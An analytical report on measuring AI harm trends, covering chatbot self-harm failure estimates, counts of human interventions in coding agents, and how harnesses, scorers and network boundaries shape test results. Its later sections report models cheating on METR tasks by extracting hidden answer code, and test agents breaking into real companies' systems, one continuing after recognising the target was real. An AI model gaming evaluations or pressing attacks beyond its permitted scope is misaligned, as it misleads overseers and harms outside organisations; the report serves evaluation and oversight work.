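Mengesha and colleagues' method starts with a question in a fixed form: how many risk events occur per period among certain subjects that have a certain opportunity for harm? In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

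The question's wording determines both the numerator and the denominator. A conversation can count as a failure even if the user comes to no harm, and one person can account for many failures. A question about deaths among teenagers who use chatbots would require different data and might have a different answer.

The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

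1. Direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as crash filings.
2. A combination of partial sources, such as surveys and market shares.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. Abstention, if that range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases normally provide only a lower bound on harm, since the true number of cases can't be smaller than the number of real cases recorded.

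Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per use, and the direction of two trends then determines the class.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The case is unclassifiable if either trend is nearly flat, within about 5%, or if the evidence can't establish its direction. Three of the five worked examples are unclassifiable. In the example of AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, one set of industry reports shows breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Estimating exposure would require a count of failed attacks, which nobody has.

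The classes don't measure the amount of harm. If use triples while harm per use halves, the trend is classed as mitigating even though total harm has grown by half.

Since the estimates are rough, the method treats each one as a log-normal distribution, which suits positive quantities that may be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the analyst's estimate is X̄, the possible true values are

X = X̄ × e^(σZ), with σ = ln(u) / 1.96

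Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and u is an uncertainty factor that the analyst chooses. With u = 2, 95% of the values lie between half the estimate and double it. A computer repeatedly draws values for harm and exposure in both periods, excludes harm values below the database's lower bound, and classifies each set of draws.

A final adjustment reduces the weight of weak trends. For each of the two trends, the program takes the difference between the share of draws pointing one way and the share pointing the other. The product of the two differences is the total weight available to the four classes, and the rest goes to "unclassifiable".

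### Chatbots and self-harm

To find the lower bound, a language model compared the entries in the AI Incident Database with the question. It found two full matches for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite entries, which describe a general pattern instead of one event.

The model also estimated how many cases each entry represented. Its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for 2024. Almost all of the increase came from two composite entries, one about the number of ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal thinking and one about chatbot personas that promote harm. The totals are so close to round numbers that the other ten entries probably represented only about 14 to 25 cases. The entry about ChatGPT users describes opportunities for the chatbot to fail rather than actual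 failures, so the model seems to have counted exposure as harm.

The growth in harm depends enormously on what one counts.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, assessed cases | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM, matching entries | 8 | 77 | 10 times |
| AIM, without duplicates and composites | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
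| Estimate from company and market data | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Under the method's rules, the program should not infer a trend when either year has fewer than three full matches. The AI Incident Database had two for 2024, but Mengesha and colleagues still cite the database counts as consistent with rising harm. These counts are too small and too mixed to add much support.

The researchers calculated the last row separately. They multiplied the number of weekly ChatGPT users by the share who live in the United States, roughly 18%, and divided the result by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

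OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of these users has one such conversation a week, that rate implies about 365,000 conversations a week in December 2025, or 1.6 million in the month. The monthly estimates add up to an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate harm, the researchers inferred from OpenAI's tests of its successive models that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired answers about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying the number of conversations each month by these shares gives 2.4 million failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

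Exposure therefore tripled while harm grew by a factor of 1.7, and the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating, with medium confidence. Using uncertainty factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, their program assigns 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to unclassifiable.

With the rounded estimates, the failure rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The difference, 68 percentage points, is the total weight that the program divides among the four classes in proportion to the draws. The 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

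The simulation also treats harm and exposure as independent estimates, but the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If they counted twice as many conversations as they should have, their estimate of failures would also double, and the ratio would stay the same. Their conclusion about whether chatbots became safer therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. The database's lower bound has no noticeable effect, because even 110,025 is far below 4 million.

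OpenAI ran those tests on conversations it considered challenging. Suppose that only a tenth of real conversations are that difficult, and that every model fails in 2% of the others. The failure rate would then fall from 7.8% to about 5.1%, with roughly 310,000 failures in 2024 and 620,000 in 2025. The trend is still mitigating, but the number of failures is much smaller, which supports the researchers' preference for trends over totals.

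The estimate also depends on ChatGPT's results holding for all other chatbots. ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to 60% over the two years, so this assumption matters more for 2025. Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently because their makers design them to agree with users.

Annual totals also hide a reversal. On the researchers' assumptions, chatbots failed in about 130,000 conversations in January 2024, about 600,000 in July 2025, and about 130,000 in December 2025. Someone comparing only the annual totals would conclude that total harm was rising, even though it fell steeply in the second half of 2025.

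### When press attention jumps

As with crash reports, a trend in incident counts is reliable only if the share of cases reported stays steady. The self-harm estimate avoids press bias by using company data. No such data exist for many other harms, so an analyst might use database counts despite that bias.

Suppose the company-based estimates are correct, but the analyst knows only the exposure and the number of cases in the press. The next table shows results from the same simulation, with the same uncertainty factors, for three possible changes in the share of cases that journalists report.

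| Share of cases reported | Apparent change in harm per conversation | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44% lower | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Doubles | 11% higher | 6% | 8% | 86% |
| Quadruples | 122% higher | 6% | 77% | 17% |

An 80% increase in the reporting share is enough to hide the whole improvement. If the share quadruples, the method gives the wrong answer with high confidence. A larger uncertainty factor would lower that confidence but wouldn't correct the direction of the error, because the draws would still centre on the inflated count.

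Such a jump is plausible. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database grew sixfold while estimated failures grew 1.7 times, so a failure was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025 as in 2024. That ratio is very uncertain because there were only two matching entries in 2024, but lawsuits over chatbot-related suicides gave journalists good reason to look for more cases. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and was still relabelling older entries when it described the change, so a comparison of its 2024 and 2025 data may mix two methods.

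Official data can have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 automated-vehicle crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million. The crash rate falls from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the program assigns 91% to mitigating. But NHTSA narrowed its reporting rule in June 2025, which lowered the 2025 count. If the true rate had stayed the same, about 740 crashes would be missing from that count. The new rule probably didn't remove that many in half a year, so the rate probably did fall, though by less than the calculation suggests.

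Any such trend is reliable only if changes in reporting could not plausibly have produced it. The crash trend probably meets this standard. Press counts of chatbot failures do not, because press attention could plausibly have doubled, which would be enough to hide the improvement.

### What companies would have to disclose

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that self-harm conversations are too private for incident reports to capture, and that measuring them requires surveys and company data. Four disclosures would replace most of the assumptions in their estimate.

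| Disclosure | Assumption it would replace |
|---|---|
| Monthly conversations by country, age group and model | That market shares and a few published user totals give the exposure |
| Conversations that detection software flags as concerning self-harm, with the software's error rates | That 0.15% applies to both years and every company |
| The failure rate in a random sample of these conversations, which people judge by a published definition | That a test on challenging conversations represents real use |
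| Every change to the software or definition, with old samples judged again by the new standard | That the measurement stayed the same |

The error rates matter because these conversations are rare. Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. If the software finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it adds almost 10,000 false cases, and only about one in eight flagged users belongs in the count. Reviewers would also need to check a sample of unflagged conversations to estimate how many the software misses.

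The sample for the failure rate needn't be large. If reviewers find undesired answers in 80 of 1,000 relevant conversations, the estimated failure rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 10%, which is precise enough to distinguish it from the earlier 20%. Because the conversations are extremely sensitive, an outside auditor could examine them at the company and publish only the counts and the definition.

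Other harms need different data. To estimate how often facial recognition leads to wrongful arrests, police departments would have to disclose how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests, and how many of those arrests turn out to be mistakes. For deepfake investment scams, social media platforms could publish how many people saw each advert before it was removed, and banks could publish how many customers lost money. These figures would still omit any scam that the platforms failed to detect, and better detection would look like an increase in scams.

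## Counting human interventions in the work of AI agents

Incident databases depend on someone outside the company noticing a failure. The developer of a coding agent has a more direct source of data, because its software can log every command the agent runs and every time a person steps in. These interventions resemble the disengagements that California used to collect, and developers have begun to publish data on them as evidence of how much their agents can do alone.

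Three units recur in these figures. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or running a command. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. A session is a series of turns, and a task may take one or more sessions.

### What could count as an intervention

| Event | Possible denominator | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts the agent | Turns, or hours of agent running time | Users who aren't watching don't interrupt |
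| The user refuses an action | Requests for permission | The requests stop if the user approves everything in advance |
| The user objects to finished work | Turns or tasks | The user may have changed the requirements |
| The agent stops to ask | Turns or tasks | Needless questions count as much as useful ones |
| A monitor blocks an action | Tool calls | Some blocks are false alarms |
| Someone later undoes the work | Tasks or lines of code, followed for a fixed period | Errors that nobody finds look like successes |

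California's old rule covered both driver takeovers and failures the system detected itself, so the closest equivalents for agents are the user's interruptions and the agent's own stops. Adding these together would be a mistake because it would make an agent that stops when it lacks a password look worse than one that guesses, even though stopping is what the developer wants.

How frequent interventions appear depends on the denominator. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from software developers, with about 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. If each prompt began one turn, there were roughly 10,300 interruptions, or 57 per 100 sessions and 0.5 per 100 tool calls.

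The number of interventions reported can depend heavily on the counting rule. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a group of agents that translated six programs from C to Rust. The agents asked for help 125 times. Another agent, standing in for the user, resolved 96 requests and passed 29 to a person. The published count is 29 interventions, or about five per program, but counting every request would give about 21 per program. The lower number measures the burden on the person, who spent roughly five minutes on each intervention, and the higher one measures how often the agents got stuck. The count of 29 also depends on a fine distinction, because it includes three restarts but excludes four other quick repairs, some of which were also restarts.

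### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed company data. It uses complete sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own products. The API data cover thousands of customers, but the researchers couldn't link the calls into sessions. They also couldn't read the records because of privacy constraints, so they used Claude to classify them.

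At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

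Anthropic explains that new users check actions one by one, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, users can interrupt more often even as they trust the agent more. The researchers acknowledge that experienced users may also set harder tasks. Their turns may also be longer, and if they lasted 1.8 times as long, experienced users would interrupt no more often per hour than new users did.

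Harder tasks had less human involvement on the API but more interruptions in Claude Code. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent's questions increased with task complexity even faster than users' interruptions did. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have asked at the right moments.

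Many interruptions had little to do with errors. In 19% of cases, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. The largest category (32%) combines corrections with technical context that the user hadn't supplied, so it doesn't separate Claude's mistakes from gaps in the request. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%).

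Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate makes this better evidence of improvement than the falling count alone, but Claude judged whether tasks succeeded, and the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

The longest turns also got longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic interprets the two trends as signs that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

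The study covers one developer, and the session data come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. On the API, the researchers couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later, or tell real actions from tests. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to deployments that take many steps.

### Approval without review

Refused permission requests are easy to count because the software records both the request and the answer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The high approval rate could mean that nearly all the actions were safe, or that users clicked without reading.

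Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so combining the two would have raised the detection rate to 89.6%.

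Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so developers working on real projects may well be more careful. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them. The drop after 50 requests may partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who click quickly see more requests.

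The new default began on 14 August 2026 for new sessions on several subscription plans. Users will now refuse fewer requests because the software asks them less often, and automated blocks will rise. A trend that spans this date would mostly reflect the product change. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works without slowing legitimate tasks. An outsider can't check that claim without knowing how many of the blocks were false alarms.

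### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures human interventions in work that the company's researchers hand to agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. In the six months before publication, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

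The denominator includes only successful tasks, so the figure doesn't show how often tasks failed despite human intervention. A task with one small hint counts the same as one with twenty corrections. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, where undetected errors are probably more common.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the share of tasks that agents complete on their own. From March to October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

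The overall success rate can change substantially with the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and in 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. In a workload of only these two kinds, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would by itself lift the overall rate from 30% to 47%. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction.

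Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development isn't comparable with these percentages. According to The Rundown AI, leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they represent.

### Data from outside the developers

Baumann and his colleagues at Stanford University obtained their sessions from programmers who had installed a logging tool and published what it recorded. These programmers are early adopters. The sample is independent of Anthropic's analysis, but about 69% of the data come from Anthropic's product, Claude Code. The 4.5% interruption rate is close to Anthropic's figure for new users.

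In another 45.7% of turns, users objected to what the agent had done by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of this pushback seems to be a normal part of getting a program right, so counting every objection as a failure would make the agents look far worse than their results.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts an objection when the user corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent's work, including by refusing a tool call. It doesn't count giving the next instruction, answering the agent's question or adding information the agent couldn't have had. This definition would be a reasonable starting point for a shared standard, though it treats a question that doubts one of the agent's choices as a correction even if the choice turns out to be right.

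Baumann and his colleagues also found that users eventually committed 59.4% of the code agents wrote, meaning that they saved it to the project's permanent history. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, cites a figure of 44% from an earlier analysis by the same group, which covered only 6,000 sessions. Because the sample grew so quickly, the increase isn't good evidence that agents improved.

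A higher survival rate may not be a good sign either. In sessions where the agent wrote almost all the committed code, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents wrote the code together. But the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as the jointly written code. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that users may have kept more of it because they checked less.

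A randomised comparison can remove some of these differences between users. *Wink* (2026) describes a live test of a system that detects when a coding agent is going wrong and steers it back. The group with the system had 4.2% fewer engineer interventions per session. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the drop came from this group having more trusting engineers, but a count of interventions still leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

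### Fewer interventions, more errors

Suppose a company's agent completes 1,000 tasks a month. In the first month, users check carefully and catch 80% of its serious errors. Over the next five months, the agent improves and users come to trust it, until they catch only 30%. Users also occasionally intervene when nothing is wrong. For simplicity, no task has more than one intervention.

| | First month | Sixth month |
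|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a serious error | 100 | 80 |
| Errors that users catch | 80 | 24 |
| Interventions where nothing was wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Interventions per 100 tasks | 12 | 3.6 |
| Errors that nobody catches | 20 | 56 |

The intervention rate has fallen by 70%, mainly because people stepped in less readily, as can happen with takeovers in test cars. The agent improved by 20%, but almost three times as many errors now end up in finished work. A company could still easily present the lower rate as a gain in autonomy. Unlike a missed driving error that causes a crash, a missed coding error may leave no trace for months.

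### Auditing the tasks nobody touched

The company can recover the missing number by taking a random sample of tasks without interventions and having skilled reviewers examine them closely. Its estimate of total failures is then

total failures = failures in tasks with interventions + tasks without interventions × share of audited tasks with failures

In the sixth month, 964 tasks had no intervention. If reviewers audit 200 of them and find serious errors in 12, the estimated number of tasks with serious errors in this group is 964 × 12/200, or about 58. Adding the 24 errors that users caught gives 82, close to the true total of 80.

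The count of 82 errors measures the agent's performance alone. Assuming that users' interventions fixed 24 of them, the remaining 58 measure the combined performance of the agent and its users. Reviewers should also check some of the tasks where users intervened, because a user can notice an error and still fail to repair it.

An audit of this size isn't very precise. The 95% interval for undetected errors runs from roughly 30 to 100. A similar audit in the first month would probably have found four or five errors, and a rise from five to twelve could still be chance. The company would need to audit more tasks or combine several months before claiming a trend. Auditing 200 tasks at half an hour each takes 100 hours, which is a significant amount of time but small compared with the work in 1,000 substantial tasks.

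The sample has to be random, and neither users nor the agent should know in advance which tasks reviewers will pick. If users choose the tasks, they may submit the ones they are proud of. Reviewers also miss errors, and a company can measure what share they miss by planting known errors in copies of finished work, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors, the real tasks they checked probably contain about 15 errors, not just the 12 they found, and the estimate for the unaudited group rises from 58 to 72. If real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, as they may be, 72 is still too low.

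Detecting rare disasters requires a different sample. If reviewers find no deleted database in 200 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the zero-event rule, or about 14 such tasks among the 964. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the level of monitoring on the stakes of an agent's actions, how reversible they are, and what its design enables it to do. The same factors can guide which tasks to audit. If 64 of the 964 tasks involved payments or deletions, reviewers could examine all 64 and a random 136 of the other 900. When combining the results, they would count each error in the second group about 6.6 times, because each audited task in that group represents about 6.6 tasks.

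### Where the comparison with driving fails

A driver usually knows within seconds whether a takeover came too late, but faulty code can pass its tests and fail months later, when a customer enters an unusual address or the company changes another program. Each task therefore needs the same follow-up period, say 90 days, before it is counted in the rate. Otherwise the newest tasks will look best because their errors have had the least time to surface.

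Many of an agent's actions can be reversed, unlike a collision. An engineer may let an agent finish a bad change in a separate copy of the code and then throw the copy away. That failure wastes some time and computing power, but no interruption appears in the log. In Anthropic's API sample, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. SWE-chat sessions average about 110 tool calls, so at the same rate there would be nearly one irreversible action per session. Sending a message to a customer or transferring money deserves a separate count, because a later correction may not undo the harm.

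The people supervising agents also differ more in skill than test drivers do. Any competent driver can see that a car is heading for a wall, but someone who asks an agent for a program may not be able to read the code. Such users may intervene less than experts because they notice fewer mistakes. Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to test and review, and that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A low intervention rate in those fields would be weaker evidence of good work than it is in software.

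No unit of agent work is as uniform as a mile. A turn can last 45 seconds or 45 minutes. If a new model does the same job in half the time, interventions per hour double even if the number per task stays the same. Tasks can be as small as renaming a file or as large as writing a compiler. Grouping them by the time a person would need, as OpenAI does, is probably the best available compromise. But that time is an estimate, and a person might need four hours for a dull task that is easy for an agent.

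### What a useful report would contain

A public report should define each kind of intervention and count it separately, alongside the number of tasks, turns, tool calls and agent-hours in the same period. It should break the results down by type of work, estimated human time and approval setting, since a session in which the user approves every action isn't comparable with one that runs unattended. It should also give the date of any change to the model or the default settings. For automated monitors, it should give the number of blocks, the share that were false alarms, and the share of planted dangerous actions that got through.

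The audit results matter most. They should include how the company chose the sample, how many tasks reviewers examined, how many serious errors they found and how severe those were, how many planted errors they missed, and how many further errors were discovered within 90 days. OpenAI could begin with its own research tasks, since it owns that work and auditing it wouldn't compromise customers' privacy. For Claude Code, Anthropic would need customers either to volunteer their sessions or to audit their own work by a common procedure and share the totals.

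## How a shared test environment shapes the score

Few customers would let outsiders audit their agents' work, so most failure rates for general AI systems come from tests. A shared test environment is a set of tasks, software and infrastructure in which evaluators test systems from several developers. Every system gets the same tasks, which avoids one problem with comparing fleets of self-driving cars that drive on different roads. But the score still depends on how the evaluator sets up each part of the environment.

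| Part | What the evaluator decides |
|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks the model attempts and how hard they are |
| Harness | Which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work it can see |
| Budget | How much time, money and computation the model may use |
| Scorer | Which results count as successes and which as failures |
| Safeguards | Whether the developer's filters against misuse stay on |
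| Network boundary | Which computers the agent can reach |

### Two harnesses for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with human players, not just on the share of games it solves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work.

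| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
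| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each harness, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At the same effort level, changing the harness adds 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high one.

The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter. An analyst therefore can't apply a fixed correction for the harness to other results. The budget matters too, since a $25,000 spending limit would have cut short all six Standard runs and none of the others.

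OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The choice of games also made a difference, since the model's official score, which comes from non-public games, was 7.8%.

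OpenAI has an interest in the harness in which its models score higher, but its argument is sound for predicting how ChatGPT will perform, because ChatGPT retains reasoning as that harness does. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models through the same minimal interface. That interface can still favour one developer if another's model depends more on retained reasoning.

ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but readers can still mix them up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Those scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as the earlier model, while the mixed comparison gives almost thirteen times.

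### What counts as solving a task

METR's tests measure a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

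| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same runs can produce very different scores depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating gives 50%, but from only four tasks. When METR excluded cheating, it lost all its data for several long tasks, which are needed to find the point at which the model starts to fail.

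METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone who wants to rely on the model, since a person who delegates a day's work and gets a copied answer hasn't received the work. That rule may underestimate what the model can do, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators with different prompts could get different results even under the same scoring rule.

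OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Scorers also make mistakes. Many tests of coding agents use automated checks, which can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. If p is the share of tasks an agent really solves, a the share of correct solutions the scorer rejects, and b the share of wrong solutions it accepts, then

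measured success rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose the scorer rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones. An agent that solves 90% of the tasks scores 81%, and one that solves 95% scores 85.5%. The better agent fails half as often, but its measured failure rate is only about a quarter lower (14.5% instead of 19%).

Undetected cheating raises the share of an agent's wrong solutions that the scorer accepts. If a scorer accepts 90% of correct solutions and rejects all wrong ones from an honest agent, an honest agent that solves 80% of tasks will score 72%. An agent that solves only 60% but cheats to get half of its wrong solutions accepted will score 74% and rank higher. An evaluator can look for scoring errors by having people check a random sample of both accepted and rejected solutions.

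The testing company Irregular sometimes gives a model an impossible hacking task and scores the techniques it uses, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Since no model can succeed, the score depends entirely on someone's judgement of those techniques and can't be averaged with success rates from ordinary tasks.

### An open network in a closed test

In many cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden information. The evaluator's network boundary is supposed to keep the attack inside the simulation. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases.

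Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, the models gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to three real organisations. Irregular's test machines had an open internet connection by mistake, so the models didn't need to break out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company had noticed that this was false.

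In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package registry removed it. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The false statement about the network also changed what the test measured. The test was meant to show how well a model could attack a permitted target. Once the model could reach real companies, the result also depended on whether it realised they were real and how it responded. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. The models worked on different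 scenarios, so Anthropic rightly cautions against treating this as a controlled comparison.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the search had missed some of the transcripts. In August, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek reports that the company found these runs while collecting material for METR's investigation. Both the numerator and the denominator of the original rate were therefore too low. Using an AI agent for the first search was a reasonable way to cover so many transcripts quickly, but the count needed an independent check.

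### One fault, several developers

Irregular tests models for several developers, and the same fault affected others. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models also had unintended internet access during testing by Irregular. In one test, the target's made-up name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real site.

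Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The public learned of the incidents from four companies over seven weeks, and at first the failures looked unrelated.

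Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the disclosures to a single scenario and says that they are "not materially separate incidents". That fits the matching domain name, but Anthropic says that each of its three July incidents involved a different scenario. Depending on the unit, the count could be one fault or four developers, and Anthropic's July disclosure alone covers three organisations and six runs. As The Record noted, Irregular's post gave no total. It used expressions such as "a handful".

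A shared test environment makes incidents happen together. Suppose four developers each have their own test environment, and each environment has a 5% chance of containing a fault that leads to a breach. The chance that all four have a breach is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. If they share one environment, that chance is 5%. The average number of developers with a breach is 0.2 in both cases, but with a shared environment either all four have a breach or none do.

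Four breaches from one faulty environment are much weaker evidence about AI models in general than four breaches from separate environments would be. Constantin concludes that we learn more from the events about managing a supplier than about what the models can do. The shared environment explains why four companies had the same problem, but the models' choices also mattered, even if the attacked site was, as Irregular says, easy for most frontier models to exploit. Irregular also says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and that most runs stayed inside the simulated network.

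### AISI's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking attempts. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI did both to measure what the models could do at their most capable. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the evaluation within about an hour.

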